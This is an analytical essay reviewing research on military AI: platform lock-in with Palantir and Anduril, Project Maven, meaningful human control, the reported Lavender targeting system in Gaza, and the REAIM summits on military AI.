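PyTorch, a rival platform first developed at Facebook, has since displaced TensorFlow in much of machine learning research. The argument about Google's influence over deep learning is therefore dated, but the one about platformization depends much less on a single product. An official at the Pentagon's AI centre was already recommending both TensorFlow and PyTorch, because he wanted military developers to have the same tools as industry and not "baby software". Ready-made models matter even more now that developers build on large language models. A company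 that offers such a model only through its own servers has more control over its users than Google had over people who downloaded TensorFlow.

### From Google to Palantir

Maven continued after Google's involvement ended. The data-analysis company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which the news article *What Palantir CEO's manifesto tells us* (2026) describes as in effect an AI-powered targeting system. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for another $2.3 billion to expand it, more than nine times what Google's managers had hoped to earn. According to the German broadcaster DW, Maven is meant to shorten the time between identifying a target and attacking it, and the US used it in the 2026 war against Iran. The employees who signed the 2018 petition were therefore right about the programme's direction, although it is not known whether it still uses any of Google's work.

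Google has also relaxed its ban on the use of its AI for weapons and surveillance, Olson (2025) reports in *To Fight Drone Wars, EU Needs Tech-Style Finance*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle and has another contract under GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI programme, according to *When algorithms go to war*, an overview by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Protest seems to have become riskier for employees. In 2024 Google staff held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel's government and military. Fifty people lost their jobs, van Hardeveld reports.

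### Palantir, Anduril and the fear of lock-in

In February 2025 Hoijtink extended the argument to defence tech, the newer, often venture-funded companies that sell software-centred military products. In *Platforms on the Frontline*, an article for the law blog Opinio Juris, Hoijtink and van der Kist argue that Palantir and Anduril are copying the business model of consumer platforms. Palantir sells software that combines an armed force's data, and sends engineers to adapt the software and train staff. Anduril makes drones and other hardware that work with Lattice, its software for connecting sensors and directing machines. The article quotes a description of this hardware as a "Trojan horse" for getting the software into the Pentagon.

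Both companies want other firms to build on their platforms. Each platform becomes more useful to the next customer as more equipment and applications connect to it, which is called a network effect. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies hoping that a few will grow enormously, give most of their money to the early leaders. Those companies can then buy competitors, as Anduril has done several times to add their technology to Lattice. Hoijtink and van der Kist expect a handful of companies to end up controlling the software that runs military equipment and operations. Switching suppliers would then cost too much, the same kind of lock-in Hoijtink had seen in civil security. They fear that governments would then struggle to hold these companies to standards such as those discussed at the REAIM summits on military AI.

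One of their comparisons is misleading. They cite an estimate that US military and intelligence agencies awarded large technology companies at least $53 billion in contracts between 2019 and 2022, and compare it with "spending" in the traditional defence industry of $2,443 billion worldwide and $916 billion in the US in 2023. Those two figures match the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's totals for all military expenditure, which include soldiers' pay and the cost of operations, so they are not the arms companies' sales. Over four years, $53 billion averages about $13 billion a year, or 1.4 per cent of the American total. The technology companies' share of what the Pentagon pays contractors must be larger, so the mistake makes the authors' case look weaker than it is.

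### One buyer, few sellers

The comparison with Facebook, Uber and Amazon is harder to defend. Those companies serve millions of customers who can't negotiate, whereas American defence companies depend on one dominant buyer. The Pentagon can insist on owning its data, require software that works with other companies' products, or pay for a second supplier. Network effects also work differently, because people join Facebook to reach their friends, while most users of a military platform work for the same customer and stay mainly because switching is difficult.

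A few large contractors also dominate the traditional arms market, and a government that buys a fighter jet depends on the manufacturer for decades. If Anduril takes business from Lockheed Martin, the Pentagon may gain choice, at least for some years. Hoijtink and van der Kist leave open whether the newcomers will break the old contractors' dominance. PAX, which is critical of both Palantir and Anduril, thinks the two companies have already challenged it successfully.

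Recent contracts suggest that the danger varies with the kind of software. The Pentagon planned to award JEDI to a single company but eventually divided its cloud work among four. It also has several suppliers of generative AI, and Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *Europe at DefTech Crossroad*, note American contracts of around $200 million for large digital companies. According to PAX, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic from GenAI.mil when the company demanded that the military not use its models for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was not locked in, since it could drop a leading supplier. The dispute also complicates the assumption that stronger state control would mean more restraint in war, because the state refused limits that the company wanted.

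Maven is better evidence for lock-in, because Palantir's software has become central to American targeting and the US Army also relies on another Palantir system, Army Vantage. But a growing budget doesn't prove dependence, since satisfied customers also spend more. The cost of moving Maven's data and users to a competitor would be more telling, as would whether other companies can connect their products without Palantir's permission.

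The Pentagon's bargaining power also depends on its purchasing rules, which Palantir and Anduril are trying to change. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, has called for a "defense Reformation" and that Anduril has published a 7,000-word set of demands. Faster buying could help small competitors, but it could also leave officials less time to negotiate terms that let them change suppliers later.

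### Selling the platform, and Europe's startups

Vanderborght and Nadibaidze, who thank the team of Hoijtink's PLATFORM WARS project for its suggestions, have studied how these companies persuade their customers. Their paper *Military demonstrations as digital spectacles* (2025) analyses promotional videos for Lattice and for TITAN, a Palantir system that processes intelligence for targeting. The Lattice video shows computer-generated aircraft crossing empty seas and mountains to hunt red dots. No civilians appear, nothing goes wrong, and the promised "human supervision" amounts to an officer working on a laptop. An Anduril executive tells viewers that the change to software-centred forces is "not optional".

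Vanderborght and Nadibaidze argue that such videos help companies claim authority over what future wars will be like and present buying their products as a duty to democracy. Their reading of the videos is convincing, but the effects are less certain. They suggest that the videos may make decision-makers more willing to use force, but they didn't study any viewers. The TITAN video also can't have won Palantir the contract to build the system, worth about $178 million, because the Army had awarded it the month before the video came out.

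Hoijtink has turned to the companies' internal work. In *Technologies That Kill and the Companies That Design Them*, Hoijtink and Jaarsma (2025) call on lawyers to examine how firms design military AI as well as how armies use it. The University of Antwerp project on European startups examines similar questions about software that lets one operator command many machines, but its published description gives only aims and no findings yet.

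Figures from the European market offer some support for the prediction of concentration. Olson reports that venture funding for European defence tech was on course to grow by 132 per cent in 2025, and that the sector's share of all European venture capital had risen to 6.2 per cent from less than one per cent before 2020. According to McKinsey's *European defense tech start-ups*, one company dominates each product category and often receives more than half the funding. Many startups also find it easier to raise large sums from American investors than from European ones. But a company that attracts most of the investment doesn't necessarily make most of the sales. In 2025 three German startups, Helsing, Quantum Systems and Stark Defence, received significant orders for drones.

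European governments may have more reason to worry about lock-in than the Pentagon, because each buys much less and has less power to dictate terms. The risk is greater for software than for cheap hardware. Ukraine bought as many as 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 for just over $2.6 billion, according to Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde, or under $600 each. An army that loses such drones every day can buy the next batch from another manufacturer, but it can't so easily replace the software that guides and connects them.

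## Agency, human control and the rules for military AI

When an officer approves a target that software has recommended, both affect what happens next, but only the officer has intentions or can stand trial. Hoijtink took up this problem before AI targeting became news. In 2019 she and Matthias Leese edited *Technology and Agency in International Relations*. Agency here means the capacity to affect what happens, and scholars disagree about whether technologies have it.

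In the book's introduction, *How (not) to talk about technology*, Leese and Hoijtink (2019) reject two views they find throughout international relations scholarship. The instrumentalist view is that technology is a neutral tool that people fully control. Scholars who see world politics as a contest for power between states tend to hold this view, treating a longer-range missile simply as something that makes its owner stronger. The essentialist view is that technology drives society towards progress or disaster, largely regardless of what people want. Leese and Hoijtink object that both views start with the finished machine and leave out the people who designed it, paid for it and keep it running, and the political choices those people made.

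In Leese and Hoijtink's own account, agency arises when people and things interact. A military drone needs a whole team on the ground, and a counter-terrorism program needs analysts to supply data and act on the results. But the program also changes what the analysts can do, for example by finding a pattern in millions of records that they couldn't find themselves. Leese and Hoijtink call technologies "political agents" only in the sense that they affect political action, and don't credit them with consciousness or free will.

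They borrow an example from the political theorist Jane Bennett. In August 2003 several power plants in Ohio and Michigan stopped supplying electricity, which changed the flow of current through the grid. A brush fire and contact between wires and trees then disabled some lines, the remaining lines overloaded, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Nobody intended the blackout, and no single person or object caused it.

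Philipp Olbrich's chapter in the book applies similar reasoning to satellite images of North Korea. The images shape what outsiders can know about human rights abuses there, and people who use them as evidence rarely question the technology. Olbrich argues that this reinforces North Korea's reputation as a pariah state and makes dialogue less likely. The images may well have that effect and still show real abuses. Hoijtink and a student, Marlene Tröstl, contrasted people's empathy for military robots with the dehumanisation of those who live where remote wars are fought, according to VU Amsterdam's *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations*.

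This approach can show that a technology made a difference, but not how large the difference was. Leese and Hoijtink think a general theory is neither possible nor desirable, and ask for detailed studies of particular cases instead. Their position is reasonable, but it means that claims about AI in war depend on how good the evidence is in each case.

### Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

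An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An AI decision-support system only recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. Public campaigning has mostly been about autonomous weapons. PAX helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and the coalition now has more than 200 organisations in over 60 countries. PAX wants a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control", the proposed standard that humans must keep substantive, not merely formal, control over the use of force.

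In answers to the Tweede Kamer (2023), the Dutch government reported that the Netherlands was one of 70 countries behind a statement on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in September 2022, and that it was trying to build the broadest possible coalitions. The scope of a treaty would depend on how it defines an autonomous weapon. PAX's *Killer Robots* defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The more common definition requires only that they do so without further human input, which leaves open whether a human has meaningful control. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles within seconds fits this definition, but an officer who switches it on briefly in an empty stretch of sea arguably keeps meaningful control over it.

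If agency arises between people and machines, control can't mean that a person stands outside the machine and directs it. Leese takes this up in his own chapter, where he uses the STS scholar Lucy Suchman's idea of "configuration" to study how people and weapons divide up tasks. He questions the clear boundary between human and computer that talk of human control presupposes. An operator watching a screen, for example, sees what sensors and software have already selected.

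The standard can still be workable despite this criticism, but only if it applies to the whole arrangement and not just to the person who presses the button. An inspector could find out what information operators receive, how long they have to decide, whether they can learn why the software chose a target, and what happens to them if they refuse. If the findings were poor, the force could change its procedures.

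### What engineers decide in advance

Engineers make some of the decisions about an autonomous weapon before any operator sees it. According to the University of Antwerp's description of Hoijtink's Deadly Design project, these include decisions about who can be killed, when and with what effects. Hoijtink planned to study them through archives, interviews with engineers and observations at military trade fairs.

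Suppose, for example, that engineers build software to recognise military lorries and must choose how confident the software has to be before it treats a vehicle as a target. Setting the level lower means the weapon will miss fewer lorries but attack more buses by mistake. The soldiers who later launch the weapon may never learn about this choice. The choice of training images also matters, as Project Maven's team found when its software had been trained without images of women in burkas.

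But the description states the project's premise, not its findings, and part of the premise is too strong. It says that engineers largely define how these weapons operate because no international restrictions exist. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to every weapon. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Armed forces write requirements and test what they buy, so they could set the confidence level themselves. Interviews with engineers could reveal how often armed forces do this and how often they leave it to the supplier.

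Hoijtink and Jaarsma extended the argument to companies in June 2025. In their view, design processes, private-sector involvement and organisational culture all affect whether a system complies with humanitarian law. For instance, a company that rewards engineers for faster targeting may produce a different system from one that rewards them for finding errors.

The policy debate has moved in the same direction, and "lawful by design" has become a common phrase. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, agree that it makes sense to consider the law at the design stage, but warn that states may rely too heavily on industry to do it. The danger is real because companies can't make some legal judgments in advance. Commanders must weigh the civilian harm they expect from an attack against its military advantage, and both depend on the circumstances at the time. Well-designed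 software can help them make that judgment.

### Lavender and the war in Gaza

*Gaza war*, an article Hoijtink wrote with Lauren Gould and Linde Arentze for The Conversation in April 2024, discusses Israel's war in Gaza, where military AI was reportedly already in use. It relies mainly on reporting by two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose journalists had spoken to 13 Israeli officials about three systems. Reportedly, Lavender estimated how likely a person was to belong to Hamas, Gospel identified buildings, and Where's Daddy? predicted when a suspect had come home.

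The systems reportedly analysed mass surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million residents. They looked for features that supposedly characterised Hamas's armed wing, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. Officers told the journalists that Gospel had helped them go from 50 targets a year to 100 in a day, and that Lavender had marked 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and said, "I had zero added value as a human". At that pace, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks.

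The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the reports. They told The Guardian that they use "information management tools" to help analysts, but no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. They said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Guardian then published a video in which a senior official of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described using machine learning as "magic powder" to help identify Hamas targets. The unit's commander had written in 2021 that such technology would remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. These statements make the IDF's description of the technology hard to accept, but they don't confirm the officers' account of how they approved individual attacks.

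Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink conclude that AI speeds up targeting, reduces human oversight and increases civilian harm, while the officers "rubber stamp" what the software produces. They also think the numbers make decisions look more objective than they are. In an interview with the Dutch radio station BNR, summarised by Utrecht University, Hoijtink added that responsibility for the harm passes to the technology.

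Their evidence on speed is suggestive but has gaps. The figure of 50 targets a year describes the period before the war, and an army at war would look for more targets with or without AI. The officer in the original quotation described a habit of spending 20 seconds, but Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones*, a summary of a later article by the same three researchers, says officers "have just 20 seconds", which suggests a time limit. The difference matters for the argument about control because, if officers chose to spend 20 seconds, their commanders could have ordered them to take longer.

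### Approving a target without controlling the decision

The officers justified the quick approvals by citing a check from early in the war, when the IDF reportedly examined several hundred of Lavender's targets manually and found that 90 per cent were correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink write that the system was used for 37,000 life-and-death decisions, but that is the number of potential targets, and nobody has shown that the IDF attacked them all.

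An invented example based on the reported features shows what such an approval might involve. An airstrike destroys a man's flat, so he moves in with his sister and later to a shelter. He gives his phone to his brother and borrows another. The WhatsApp group for his old street includes a militant. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they resemble the pattern the software is designed to detect, so he receives a high score. An officer sees his name, knows that the system is supposed to be right nine times in ten, and approves him as a target.

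The officer could have refused, so a human formally decided. But the officer didn't choose the features or the score at which a name appears, and can't find out in 20 seconds why the man moved. The officer would need a reason to refuse, and there is none on the screen. The most important decisions came earlier, when somebody chose the features and somebody else accepted a sample check as sufficient. According to The Conversation, one officer told +972 that the protocol didn't require certainty about each target because the results were good enough on average.

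Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink observe that civilians who flee often change address and pass phones to relatives, which the system treats as suspicious. As a war displaces more people, more civilians fit the pattern, so a 90 per cent rate measured in the first weeks could fall as the fighting continues. Civilians can't easily protect themselves, because they know that somebody is watching but not which behaviour will count against them. The researchers call this "psychic imprisonment".

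They are right that a human in the loop is not a reliable safeguard, but their evidence that AI inherently reduces control is weaker. If the same software sent each name to an analyst who had a day to investigate it, the analyst might know more about the man than one working without the software. According to the officers, the IDF used the time the software saved in Gaza to approve more targets.

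### Does AI make attacks more precise?

Supporters of military AI say that better information leads to more accurate attacks and fewer civilian deaths. Israeli officials have made this claim about Gaza, and Just Security reported in December 2023 that they spoke of using AI to wage war with "surgical precision". In Utrecht University's *Does AI really reduce casualties in war?*, Gould calls the general claim "highly questionable", because AI also shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it.

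Both sides could be right, one about deaths per attack and the other about total deaths. If AI halves the civilian deaths in an average attack but an army carries out ten times as many attacks, total deaths rise fivefold. A bomb that kills a militant at home with his family also counts as precise if precision means hitting the intended target. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group, Suchman (whose concept Leese used) argues that a technology once justified as an aid to obeying the law of war now appears as a means of producing targets on an industrial scale.

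Evidence from Gaza can't settle the question, because AI was only one of several things that affected the death toll. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* says Israel's own military data imply that 83 per cent of the Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians. Even if that share is right, it can't be attributed to AI alone, because the analysis also attributes the deaths to Israel's tactics and to how many civilian deaths commanders were willing to accept. The Utrecht summary calls the whole conflict an "AI-driven war" and gives its total death toll of 39,324, which implies a larger role for AI than anyone has established. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare attacks that began with a software recommendation with similar attacks that didn't, and the IDF has not released the records they would need.

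The same dispute has followed the US strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

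### Distributed agency and blame

Gould says that officers shift responsibility to the technology, companies reply that they don't control how armies use it, and governments often deny using it. A theory that treats agency as spread across people and machines could seem to give all three groups an excuse. Leese and Hoijtink saw this problem in 2019. They wrote that traditional legal and ethical categories become harder to apply once agency no longer requires intention or free will, but they didn't propose a solution.

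Bennett used the 2003 blackout to show how a chain of things could produce an event nobody intended, but the official inquiry still found fault with people. Trees near power lines helped to cause the blackout, and the inquiry criticised the Ohio utility FirstEnergy for, among other failings, not keeping them trimmed. In the same way, Lavender can have contributed to a death without being to blame for it, and the blame can fall on those who chose its features, accepted its error rate or approved its targets. Claudia Aradau, whom Leese and Hoijtink interviewed for the book, insists that researchers who treat people and things alike in their analysis should still ask how unequal power arises.

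On this view, distributed agency gives investigators more people to question, but a court may still be unable to convict any of them. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an engineer who chose a threshold, a commander who accepted a sample check and an officer who trusted that check may each have known too little. The state that carried out the attack would still be responsible under international law, but if it keeps the records secret, outsiders can't establish what each person did.

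### Treaties and the REAIM summits

Hoijtink's concern about human control doesn't amount to a position on a ban on autonomous weapons. The Deadly Design description gives the arguments for and against these weapons without choosing a side, and the Gaza article with Gould and Arentze calls for neither a ban nor a treaty. The article's argument is still relevant to what a treaty would need to cover, because a ban limited to weapons that attack without human action would not cover Lavender, whose targets are each approved by an officer.

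Diplomats have begun to address this gap. At United Nations talks on military AI in 2026, states and experts discussed decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. Marta Bo (2026), a researcher at the Asser Institute, welcomed the broader scope.

The other main forum is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with governments, companies, researchers and campaigners attending, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023*. It led to a non-binding "call to action" that about 60 countries endorsed, including the United States and China. It also led to a commission of experts, GC REAIM. The title of the commission's final report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), reflects the same interest in design as Hoijtink's work. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about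 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. The United States and China did not.

Hoijtink has said little in public about REAIM. She sat on a panel about the realities of algorithmic warfare at the summit in The Hague, but the account by HCSS, a Dutch think tank, quotes only its own research director, Tim Sweijs. Her clearest comment is an aside from February 2025, when she and van der Kist warned that lock-in could weaken frameworks such as REAIM, "if they are to survive the next Trump Administration at all".

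The doubt has proved partly justified. REAIM held a third summit, but the United States did not support the result. The change of government in Washington doesn't fully explain the loss of support, because China had already withheld its endorsement in Seoul and more than twenty other countries also no longer gave their support. Even full support would have left much of Hoijtink's concern unresolved, since none of the three documents is legally binding and a government can endorse human responsibility in general terms while its officers approve targets in 20 seconds.
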